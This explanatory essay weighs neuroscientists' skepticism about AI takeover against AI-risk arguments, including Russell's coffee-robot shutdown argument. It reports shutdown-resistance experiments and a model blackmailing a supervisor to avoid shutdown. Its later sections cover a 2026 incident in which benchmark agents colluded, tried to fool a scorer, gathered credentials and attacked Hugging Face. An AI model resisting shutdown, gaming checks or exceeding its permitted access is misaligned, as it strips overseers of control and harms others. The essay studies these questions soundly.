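# Is expert skepticism about advanced AI a reliable signal? The disagreement between AI-risk researchers and neuroscientists

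## The dispute and the questions it mixes together

AI-risk researchers, who come from computer science, philosophy, physics and other fields, study whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Since 2019, several people who study the brain have argued publicly that the best-known fear, a takeover by machines, rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. AI-risk researchers have answered them in detail. A reader who can judge neither the neuroscience nor the computer science has to decide whether to defer to the skeptics. Deferring means adopting a belief because someone better placed to judge it holds it, without evaluating the reasons oneself.

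In a 2019 Scientific American essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun discussed the idea that a sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive. They wrote, "To a neuroscientist, this line of reasoning is puzzling." Two years later Jeff Hawkins, an engineer turned brain theorist, wrote in his book *A Thousand Brains* that people seemed to make the arguments about AI risk "without any understanding of what intelligence is."

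In each remark, the writer gives reasons that anyone can examine, but also asks for trust on the basis of a credential. The argument is that the writer knows brains, and brains are the best example of intelligence anyone has, so the writer should know what an intelligent machine would do. Whether that follows depends on who counts as a domain expert here. A domain expert has recognised training and work in the field that the question belongs to, and it is not obvious which field that is.

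### What AI-risk researchers claim

Zador and LeCun wrote against a picture of "power-hungry robots" that choose to take over the world. AI-risk researchers describe a less dramatic scenario, in which a company builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) and gives it an objective. AGI is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The researchers expect the objective to differ somewhat from what the company wanted, because people are bad at writing down everything they care about. They call it misalignment when a system pursues something its makers or users didn't intend. They also expect a capable system to work out that some goals, such as staying switched on or controlling more resources, help with almost any objective. They call these instrumental goals.

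Together, the two give the machine a reason to stop people from correcting it, even with no hatred or survival instinct in its design. If it can also plan better than the people who want to switch it off, they may fail to do so. The worst outcomes would be existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. AI-risk researchers disagree widely about how likely any of this is, and someone who thinks the chance is small can still consider it far too large to accept.

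### The exchange from 2019 to 2026

Anthony Zador is a professor of biology at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York who, according to a profile in The Transmitter, studies the neural circuits behind decisions that connect sensation and movement. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, and in 2019 he was Facebook's chief AI scientist. Zador and LeCun's essay rests on the idea that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and dominate, and that a machine won't have one unless somebody builds it in. They still expected armies to turn AI into weapons and thought it might upend much of the economy.

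LeCun shared the essay online, and an argument broke out in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a transcript of it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, objected that a machine needs only a goal, not an instinct, to behave in the way he feared. Bengio acted as a sort of referee. By the end, Zador had agreed that aligning a machine's values with human ones is important and "not a solved problem," though he still thought killer robots were a distraction from more serious issues. LeCun's last complaint was that they were "arguing about the sex of angels" until someone had the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI.

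Bengio also suggested that they might be divided because LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9 percent probability that people could fix the alignment problem, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk. The number was Bengio's own, and neither LeCun nor Zador had given one. If Bengio was right, part of the disagreement was about how much risk to tolerate, and a neuroscientist has no special authority on that question.

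Hawkins joined the dispute with his 2021 book. He designed the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, before founding Numenta, a company that studies the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain. His views show that someone can doubt the danger of advanced AI and still expect progress toward it. He thinks that the principles of the neocortex are within reach and that engineers can copy them into a machine, and in a 2020 interview he guessed that the work would take less than twenty years. He does not expect such a machine to threaten anyone's existence, because he sees intelligence as something like a map, with no wishes of its own.

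In a 2022 podcast interview, Blake Richards, who works on neuroscience and computer science at McGill University, questioned whether AGI is a coherent idea, since a system good at one thing need not be good at others. He was not much worried about extinction. He was more specific than most participants on either side about what would change his mind on how far existing methods could go. He would reconsider if systems were scaled up without new architectures or new ways of feeding them data, and nobody could find weird behaviour in them however hard they tried.

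On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. Richards replied in the magazine Noema with *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the Montréal researchers Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar. They called extinction by a rogue superintelligence "an extremely unlikely scenario" but also "not an impossibility." They objected mainly to the word "priority", because they feared that talk of extinction would draw laws, money and attention away from surveillance, disinformation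 and the military misuse of AI.

All of this except the 2023 exchange took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Zador's puzzlement and Hawkins's complaint were about much less capable machines than today's.

In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation held a workshop for about seventy researchers and program managers from neuroscience, AI, robotics and neighbouring fields. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) collects personal statements from those who attended, including some participants in the dispute. Zador's statement is mostly about what engineers could still learn from animals, but he briefly mentions alignment. He notes that people have harnessed the cooperative instincts of social species through domestication, and he thinks those instincts could offer inspiration for aligning AI. This is at least consistent with his 2019 concession,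 since he would have little reason to look for inspiration on a problem he considered closed. Richards wrote about the principles that brains and computers share and did not discuss extinction. He did list "lack of autonomy" among the weaknesses that AI researchers are now trying to repair, although machines that act on their own are just what AI-risk researchers worry about.

Zador has since become more definite about what is missing. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Zador, Fellous and colleagues identify three gaps that they think larger models alone are unlikely to close: AI copes badly with the physical world, it does not go on learning as animals do, and it wastes energy and data. They also grant that current methods may keep producing gains, and they want alternatives ready "whether the current paradigm plateaus in three years or in fifteen." In an April 2026 essay, *Can AI do neuroscience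 without understanding?*, Zador warned that AI offers neuroscience prediction without understanding, much as epicycles did for astronomy. These doubts concern what AI can do and what it is good for, so someone could share all of them and still fear a future machine that closes the gaps.

### Why the camps are not professions

The skeptics come from computer science as well as neuroscience. A computer scientist co-wrote the sentence that begins "To a neuroscientist," and Hawkins trained as an engineer. Four people wrote the Noema essay, and only Richards has a post in neuroscience. Three of the four belong to Mila, the Montréal AI institute that Bengio founded, so Bengio and some of his firmest critics are colleagues. Richards now also manages research in the Google team that Agüera y Arcas started. The term "skeptical neuroscientists" is therefore best kept for a few named brain researchers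 who have publicly called an AI takeover very unlikely. LeCun and Agüera y Arcas are their allies from computing.

Training in neuroscience does not reliably produce the skeptical view either. Demis Hassabis earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience before he co-founded DeepMind, and he signed the 2023 statement. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, argued that same year that AI could replace humanity and that governments should cap the size of the models companies train. Like Hawkins, Hoel separates the thinking part of the brain from the drives underneath it, and he compares a language model to a neocortex with nothing attached. But he regards drives as the easy part, since grasshoppers have them, and expects engineers to add them soon.

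The 2025 workshop produced a similar spread of views. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at Rochester whose laboratory borrows ideas from the brain, told Fellous and colleagues that fears of today's language models turning into the Terminator are misplaced. He predicted that the first genuinely human-like AI would arrive by the mid-2030s and would not be a language model. He warned that control would become urgent if people put it to work, though he does not expect it to try to eradicate humanity. Shihab Shamma, who studies the auditory cortex at the University of Maryland, found the prospect of far superior systems within a few decades "disturbing." He had the impression that very few of the scientists present believed there is a limit to what such systems can become.

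That is one man's impression of people who had chosen to attend a workshop on brains and AI, and it is about as close as anyone has come to measuring opinion among brain researchers. Existing surveys cover people who work on AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts about the sources of their disagreement. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that AI researchers engaged far more with near- and medium-term harms than with existential risk, although a larger group did worry about controlling future systems. No published survey seems to have put such questions to neuroscientists, so we don't know whether Zador and Hawkins speak for most of their colleagues or for very few. That is a reason to distrust any general claim in this debate about what neuroscientists think.

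### Four questions that people treat as one

Someone who calls the fear of AI overblown may be answering any of four questions: whether people can build human-level AI, when they will, whether it would be dangerous, and whether the danger should be a priority now. People can agree on one of these and disagree on another, and brain science is much more relevant to some than to others.

Neuroscience has most to offer on whether people can build advanced AI at all. The brain is proof that a physical object can be intelligent, and neuroscientists know something about the mechanisms it uses and machines lack. But they disagree even on this question. Michael Stryker, a neurobiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told the workshop that a real AI needs a model of the world and that large language models have none. In the introduction to the same volume, Fellous and colleagues write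 that these models seem to have one, but that not everyone agrees.

If advanced AI requires new discoveries from neuroscience laboratories, neuroscientists are well placed to guess how long those discoveries will take. But if companies can build it with larger models and more chips, neuroscientists are no better placed to predict when it will arrive than anyone else who follows the industry.

The question of whether advanced AI would be dangerous is harder to assign to a single field. It depends on whether intelligence comes with drives, which is partly a question about brains, and Zador and Hawkins's expertise is most relevant there. It also depends on which objectives companies will train into their machines and whether the people in charge would notice a fault in time. Those are questions about machine learning, security and commercial pressure.

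Of the questions in this dispute, how much priority AI risk deserves has the least to do with the brain. Richards and colleagues compared the risk to asteroid strikes, which could end civilisation but receive little government spending because the chance is low and other problems are more pressing. That is a judgment about budgets and attention, and it can differ widely from a judgment about danger. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 statement, but two days later he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he does not think AI threatens human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI belongs in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over." Richards and his co-authors rejected that priority but were willing to call extinction possible. Anyone who counts signatures as votes on whether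 AI could kill everyone will misread Schneier, and probably others.

### What a reliable signal is

An expert's opinion is a reliable signal when the expert is more likely to voice it if it is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely. A mechanic who tells every customer that the brakes are fine will often be right, since most brakes are fine, but customers learn nothing about their own brakes from hearing it. They would learn something if he said it mainly when the brakes were fine. Similarly, the skeptical neuroscientists' puzzlement at the takeover argument is evidence against it only if they would have been less likely to find it puzzling had it been correct. Their eminence and sincerity are not enough to establish that.

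One way to decide how much to trust someone's judgments is to check their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. The skeptical neuroscientists have mostly given no numbers to check. "Extremely unlikely" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and those probabilities would justify very different policies.

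A base rate is how often something happens in a class of comparable cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts issued 200 warnings of disaster from new technologies and ten came true. The base rate would be 5 percent, and a sensible person would start near that figure before looking at the details of the next warning. But it is hard to choose the right class. People who fear AI often point to the species that humans have wiped out. Richards and colleagues answered that less intelligent species have also destroyed more intelligent ones, and cited the plants of the Late Devonian, whose spread changed the atmosphere and may have helped to kill three-quarters of all species. Both sides are looking for a base rate in the history of life, but they get different answers because they disagree about which past extinctions resemble the one that AI might cause.

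## Whether an intelligent machine would resist control

In their Scientific American essay, Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence in this sense is a means of reaching goals, and the goals have to come from somewhere else. In animals, they came from natural selection. Creatures that tried to survive and reproduce left more descendants, so even the simplest organisms have those goals built into their nervous systems as instincts. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never had to evolve a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun conclude that a machine's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, and that it won't have a drive to dominate unless someone gives it one.

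They also explained why so many people expect the opposite. Our ancestors were primates, often violent ones, and intelligence helped them rise in the group and have more offspring, so people associate intelligence with ambition. Zador and LeCun suggested that we would see less of a connection if we had descended from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. The males have looser social ties and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are largely solitary. The females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over access to females. Zador and LeCun took this as a sign that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

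The animals do show that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a desire to dominate others. But AI-risk researchers mostly think a machine would want power as a means to its other goals. The male elephants fit that idea fairly well, since they fight for dominance in order to mate. Elephants don't have to reason this out, because natural selection gave them the drive, but a machine that can plan might arrive at the same behavior by reasoning. Also, even if evolution gave animals their survival instinct, it doesn't follow that nothing else could make a machine try to survive.

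LeCun later used orangutans in a better argument. If instrumental goals were as strong as built-in ones, he argued, even unsociable animals would try to dominate each other, because power would help them get whatever else they wanted. This at least addresses what AI-risk researchers believe. But an ape living alone in a forest has little to gain from ruling other apes and could get hurt trying, which may be why orangutans don't seek power.

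### Russell's coffee robot

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell replied with mathematics that he called trivial. He described a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that chooses actions step by step to maximize its expected total reward. The agent is a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell pointed out that the best plan always includes pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched off.

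An example with invented numbers makes his proof easier to follow. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and the probability that someone switches it off first is p = 0.1. It could disable its off switch, but with probability q the attempt fails or people retaliate, and then there is no coffee. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p, or 0.9, if it leaves the switch alone, and 1 − q if it disables the switch. Disabling is therefore the better choice whenever q is smaller than p. At q = 0.02, the expected reward from disabling is 0.98, which is higher than 0.9, but at q = 0.3 it is only 0.7.

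In Russell's own version the button always works, so q is zero and disabling is the better choice for any p above zero. No discovery about the brain could overturn that result, which refutes the idea that a machine needs a survival instinct before it will resist shutdown. But the result does not show that a real machine would face such favourable odds or have fetching coffee as its only goal.

Zador argued that killing people would almost never be the best way for a coffee-fetching robot to avoid being switched off. A robot that wasn't omnipotent would have to worry about retaliation, he wrote, and people might build "protector robots" that were at least as well armed. An omnipotent robot would have endless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared killing people to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but hardly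 the natural answer.

In the example's terms, Zador was saying that q is large. That is probably true of most machines today, since people can still overpower them. But q falls as a machine gets better at predicting people and choosing when to act, and AI-risk researchers worry about machines that can out-plan the people in charge of them. How low q could go depends on computer security, on what companies connect their machines to, and on how quickly anyone notices that something is wrong. Neuroscientists are no better placed to estimate those things than many other people, and are probably worse placed than security engineers.

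Zador also conceded more with his force field than he seems to have intended. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid. A machine might prevent people from correcting it without ever hurting anyone, and Zador's objection was mostly about harm.

The other weakness in the example is that the robot has only one goal. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that a real agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying switched on could help with one of those goals but set back the goals as a whole. A catastrophe would also ruin most goals. So anyone who expects machines to resist shutdown even when staying on would lead to catastrophe has to assume that the machines care little about people, or that they care more about something else. Thorstad argues that the people who rely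 on this assumption have not defended it, though he does not claim to have shown that it is false.

He adds that a request to shut down gives the robot information. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and an accident is worth −10. Someone reaches for the switch, and the robot infers a 20 percent chance that this person has seen an accident coming. Carrying on is now worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2, and stopping is worth 0. The robot stops, although nobody has trained it to value obedience. In one version of this approach, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the machine is unsure what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence. Russell favoured something similar in the debate, where he said that machines should be uncertain about their objectives. He was warning about machines that pursue a fixed objective, as he thought nearly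 all AI did at the time. The approach still depends on the robot giving accidents a negative value.

Others have tried to prove more than Russell did. In 2024, Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better while running will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad objects that an agent with any respect for human wishes would care, once somebody had asked it to stop. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assumed that training is equally likely to produce any objective that fits the training data, and constructed a new situation in which most of those objectives favour staying on. Thorstad answers that trained models carry over what they have learned. He argues that a model that would not steal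 a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because its training data included no albino snakes. He accepts the mathematics of both results but disputes whether real machines satisfy the assumptions, so the remaining disagreement is about what training actually produces.

### Safeguards and wrong objectives

LeCun said he understood the coffee argument perfectly well but thought it would matter only in a "fantasy world" where engineers were smart enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them moronic objectives with no safeguards. He compared this to building cars without brakes, which would kill people but which he saw no reason for anyone to do. He argued that the robot would have no drive to survive once it had delivered the coffee, and that its designers would write safeguards into its objective and keep a way to add more. Even a superintelligent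 machine, he said, would be vulnerable to physical attack, much as a virus can kill a person who is infinitely more intelligent. He also argued that a second machine built only to stop the first would beat it, given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

Suppose the designers in this invented example add a penalty c for touching the switch. Disabling it is now worth 1 − q − c, and at q = 0.02 any penalty above 0.08 makes the robot leave it alone. So LeCun was right that a simple term can prevent this, and the term doesn't have to be large. But this penalty covers only the switch, and the robot could still gain by locking the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch. Richard Mallah, another participant, said that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that people have strong economic reasons to start making money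 from AI before it is safe enough.

Safeguards can also make a machine worse at its job. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to have no preference between short and long runs, so that they would have no motive to prolong their own. The method worked in small simulated worlds where the agents collect coins. They did nearly as well as possible in whatever time they had, and they chose the length of the run more or less at random. Thorstad objects that such an agent will pass up a longer run even when it could collect many times more coins. He thinks this is a lot to give up to guard against a danger that nobody has properly established. Someone more worried than Thorstad could conclude instead that companies in a hurry will be tempted to leave this kind of safeguard out.

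LeCun's point that the robot no longer has a reason to preserve itself after delivering the coffee applies only to tasks that end. Elliot Olds, whose comment had started the argument, gave the example of a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, a task that is never finished.

Russell responded to the claim that nobody would be so stupid by saying that people were already doing it. Social media companies, he said, had built systems to select whatever content got the most clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app about two years earlier. Russell said this supported his point, because Facebook's system was not especially clever, but it reached billions of people for hours a day and its designers had given it the wrong objective. LeCun thought the story was unremarkable, because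 people had noticed bad side effects and corrected them, as they had when early jetliners lost their wings.

Russell was right that able people had given a powerful system a bad objective, though they had been able to change it, as LeCun pointed out. By the end LeCun thought they might agree on a good deal: nobody can foresee everything an objective will lead to, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when problems appear. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and whose objective nobody could modify. But the coffee robot is an example of a machine with a reason to prevent the update. Facebook's ranking system could not detect that engineers planned to rewrite it, and successful corrections to machines that could not resist are only weak evidence that people could correct machines able to do so.

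Zador's concession that value alignment is unsolved therefore looks more important. He and LeCun had concluded in their essay that AI would be safe because intelligence serves whatever goals we set for it. If nobody yet knows how to set a machine's goals reliably, their conclusion rests on the hope that engineers will learn how. Zador also said that technologies often have profound unintended effects, and admitted that social media's disruption of politics had surprised him. He allowed that "killer robots" might serve as a metaphor for all the frightening things AI could lead to. Zador sounded less confident that AI would be safe in the debate that followed than in the essay, which is a reason to be careful about deferring to a short public dismissal.

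### Hawkins's map and Byrnes's Judge

Hawkins reached a similar conclusion from a theory of one part of the brain, the neocortex. In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview about his book *A Thousand Brains*, he defined intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. He believes that the neocortex consists of about 150,000 small columns, which each learn their own models and vote on what is out there. His book compares the resulting model to a map, which people can use for good or ill but which "has no motivations on its own."

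He thought the fear of misalignment depended on two improbable assumptions: that a machine would accept our first request and then ignore all later ones, and that it would seize enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it. In his view, designers would have to go out of their way to give a machine such motives. He expected them to build in safety instead, like the system in his car that follows his commands until it detects something dangerous. He told the podcast's host that intelligent machines would sometimes ignore our commands for safety reasons like this, but he did not expect them to do so because they had developed their own goals.

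Yet Hawkins wants machines that get things done. In the interview he imagined sending a thousand or ten thousand robot engineers to Mars to build a habitat, and he wrote in the book that nobody would want to find the robots lying around in the sun. A map alone would not build anything, so something has to make the robots work. In people, on his account, the older parts of the brain do this. In his example, the old brain is hungry, and the neocortex calmly identifies food along the river and more food across a field where tigers live. The old brain recognises "tiger" as dangerous and rejects the second option.

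Steven Byrnes, an AI-risk researcher who works on how to give brain-like machines safe motives, reviewed the book in 2021. He credits Hawkins with getting him interested in the subject and accepts most of the framework. He warns that many neuroscientists would object to such a clean line between old and new brain, but he thinks Hawkins is right in spirit and agrees that goals are separate from intelligence. He wants to know which algorithm goes into the Judge, his name for the part that approves or rejects plans.

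In Byrnes's picture, the learning part of the robot proposes a plan and predicts the results, and the Judge rates the plan as good or bad. The Judge has to be fairly simple, because an intelligent Judge that understood the world would need motives of its own, and the designers would then have to solve the problem of giving it the right ones. But a simple Judge can't understand the plans. For example, the Judge might rate a colony on Mars as good. The robot works out that a colony needs an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant. The Judge has no concept of a lubricant. It can only record that this pattern of activity in the learning part tends to lead toward something it already rates as good. Working backwards in this way, it builds up a memory of which thoughts are good and which are bad, so the robot can look for lubricant without repeating the whole chain of reasoning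 each time.

Misalignment can enter in two places. One is the rule inside the Judge, which may poorly reflect what its designers wanted. Researchers call this outer misalignment. Byrnes imagines a machine that runs a company and has a Judge that approves only of a higher share price. The machine makes good business decisions for a year or two, then works out that it could raise the price much further by tampering with the stock exchange.

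The other place is the Judge's memory. The Judge recorded a value for each kind of thought before the outcome was known, and that value may differ from the one it would have given the actual result. This mismatch is called inner misalignment. Byrnes's example is Hawkins himself, whose book has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain. Hawkins's own brain has an old part that supplies motives, as he describes, and he likes the idea that the newer part can defy it. Byrnes found it remarkable that Hawkins could still see no way for an artificial version to go wrong.

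Byrnes also uses the Judge to explain how a machine could ignore later requests without anyone having designed it to. In his example, the coffee robot's owner is about to say "fetch the tea instead." The robot foresees that hearing this would make it want only tea, and the coffee would never arrive. The Judge still favors getting coffee, so it rejects that future and approves a plan in which the robot doesn't hear the new order. Hawkins had called such a machine improbable because nobody would choose to build one. In Byrnes's account, nobody has to choose this, because the behavior follows from giving the robot a goal and the ability to foresee a change of goal. A separate safety module would help while the machine was still fairly stupid. Once the machine was much cleverer than the simple module guarding it, the module would probably keep working only if the machine also wanted it to.

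One reader of the review suggested that the Judge could be a complicated neural network trained only to recognise patterns, which would need no motives of its own. Byrnes was open to this, though he didn't know how anyone would train it. He says that the problem is unsolved and that Hawkins wrote as if it were nearly solved, but he does not claim that disaster is certain. Because he grants so much of Hawkins's neuroscience, their disagreement is a useful test of how much that neuroscience can settle. Two people can agree that the neocortex is a map without motives and still disagree about the danger, because the danger depends on the rest of the machine.

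### Experiments on shutdown

LeCun's complaint that no one had a design for autonomous AI was somewhat persuasive in 2019. He said engineers trained their systems in advance, so none could spontaneously depart from its original behaviour. That is no longer true, and researchers can now test some of these claims on real systems.

Thorstad calls a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive so far. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer more problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4.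 Grok 4 still resisted 2 percent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Thorstad gives several reasons not to read much into this. The task was harmless, so it doesn't show whether a model would resist when the alternative was a catastrophe. It was also one study of one task. Most of the stubborn behaviour came from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being less safe than others.

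He also cites a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, who suspected that the instructions were unclear. When they told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they were being shut down to be erased and replaced by a more capable system. This is hard to reconcile with a survival instinct, which should have made the models resist more.

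The results so far partly support both sides. Zador and LeCun were right to doubt that an intelligent machine would value its own survival for its own sake. Russell was right that a machine may still interfere with its own shutdown in order to finish a task. The results also give some support to LeCun's view that simple safeguards work, since a plain instruction was enough in most models. Whether that is good enough depends on the stakes. A 2 percent failure rate means 200 failures in 10,000 runs, which hardly matters for maths problems but could matter a great deal at a power station.

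Another experiment, by Lynch and colleagues in 2025, looks more like self-preservation. They gave Anthropic's Claude 4 a set of fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad accepts this as a sign that some current systems may resist in some situations, but he thinks they are still far from a machine that would resist at the cost of a catastrophe. The situation was also artificial, since the emails supplied the blackmail material. Still, the experiment suggests a possibility that the 2019 essay left out. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of characters who fight to survive, so a model might pick up something like a survival instinct without natural selection and without anyone intending it.

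### What drove the agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into software. During the test, hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, joined them on contract.

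About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A fault in the benchmark had given many of them impossible tasks, and they had started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to check the record of their work and disqualify answers obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

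Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, and for about 60 this seemed to be the main motive. Eighty-nine were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. Most had several motives. An AI model classified the motives and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail, so the exact counts deserve little weight, but far more agents were interested in the scorer than in helping other agents.

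This looks a lot like Russell's robot. The agents had a task and a belief about how someone would mark it, and they broke into another company's computers as a step toward a good mark. They also gathered access and credentials that might be useful later, which is a typical instrumental goal. They didn't need to hate people or want to rule them to do any of this. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks but rarely about deceiving humans.

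The incident also counts against the expectation that machines will cling to their own existence. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs or ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. One that still had plenty of time left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others helped when they expected nothing in return. A robot that cared only about its own cup of coffee would not do this, so Russell's model doesn't fully describe these agents either. Zador and LeCun had suggested that descendants of elephants might see intelligence mainly as an aid to cooperation. These agents cooperated very well, but they did so with each other and against the limits that people had set, so a cooperative machine won't necessarily cooperate with people.

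Hawkins and LeCun had both counted on built-in safeguards, and the agents did have some scruples. One asked the others whether they objected to its emailing a researcher for access to a dataset, and it dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. At least one agent decided not to join the attack. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that ethical concerns only rarely changed what the agents did, even though many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One gave this reason for going on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful considered alerting a human, and none did. These findings count against Thorstad's more hopeful suggestion that agents will have learned to respect what people want, though he was mainly concerned with clear and urgent requests to stop.

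The incident offers little evidence about whether the agents would have fought a shutdown. A large share of them stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of those locked out mistook the loss of access for a service fault and decided to wait. People could still stop the agents at that point, so q was high, as Zador would have expected. But OpenAI has said that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July, and the investigators had not agreed to examine that.

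The investigation had other limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI models to read them. They could not run the main model involved, an unreleased one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. An agent's written reasoning may also not show everything that caused its behaviour. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. LeCun could still say that engineers chose a bad objective and will now choose a better one. To know whether that is likely to work, someone would have to find out which part of the training made these agents so persistent and whether OpenAI could have predicted this.

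## Whether knowledge of the brain limits what machines can do

A machine that resists correction endangers humanity only if it is also very capable. Some skeptical neuroscientists think that AI-risk researchers take this capability for granted. This question is closer to the neuroscientists' own field, since it is partly about what brains can do that machines can't. Richards argues that intelligence is always specialised. Hawkins argues that today's AI lacks the neocortex's way of modelling the world. Zador and many of his colleagues argue that human thought rests on the much older ability to move around and handle things.

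### Richards and the no-free-lunch theorem

In his 2022 interview, which Byrnes quotes at length in *Response to Blake Richards*, Richards started from the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert proved the first version for machine learning in the 1990s. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely.

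To see why, suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of three inputs. There are eight such rules, and someone picks one at random. You learn that the first two inputs both give 1, and you have to guess the third. Two of the eight rules fit. One gives 1 for the third input and the other gives 0, and they are equally likely, so you will be right half the time whether you expect patterns to continue or to break. Byrnes tells a similar story about dice in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, where the hints are useless because each answer was rolled separately.

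Richards concluded that a system literally good at everything cannot exist. But he said the proof covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody needs an AI to do, and that there is no proof about the tasks people care about. For those he had only an intuition, which he suspected LeCun shared, that designers must eventually decide where a system will "place its bets." Those bets could be as broad as a human's, or perhaps somewhat broader, but he didn't think one system would ever predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about your grandmother's latest visit.

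The theorem therefore gives his argument little support. It rules out a machine that is good at every conceivable task, but no AI-risk researcher's argument depends on such a machine. Wolpert also says that nobody should read the theorems as claiming that all problems are equally likely. But he warns the other side that pointing out that the real world is not uniformly random doesn't establish which algorithm will do well in it. An algorithm succeeds to the extent that it matches the problems it is given, so a single algorithm can be good at many tasks only if those tasks have something in common.

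Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real datasets have patterns that most possible datasets lack. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, so data with a pattern has low complexity. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of strings of a given length can be shortened by k bits or more, which for k = 20 is fewer than one in 500,000. Almost all the possible datasets that the no free lunch theorem averages over are therefore patternless noise, whereas the real datasets they examined compress very well.

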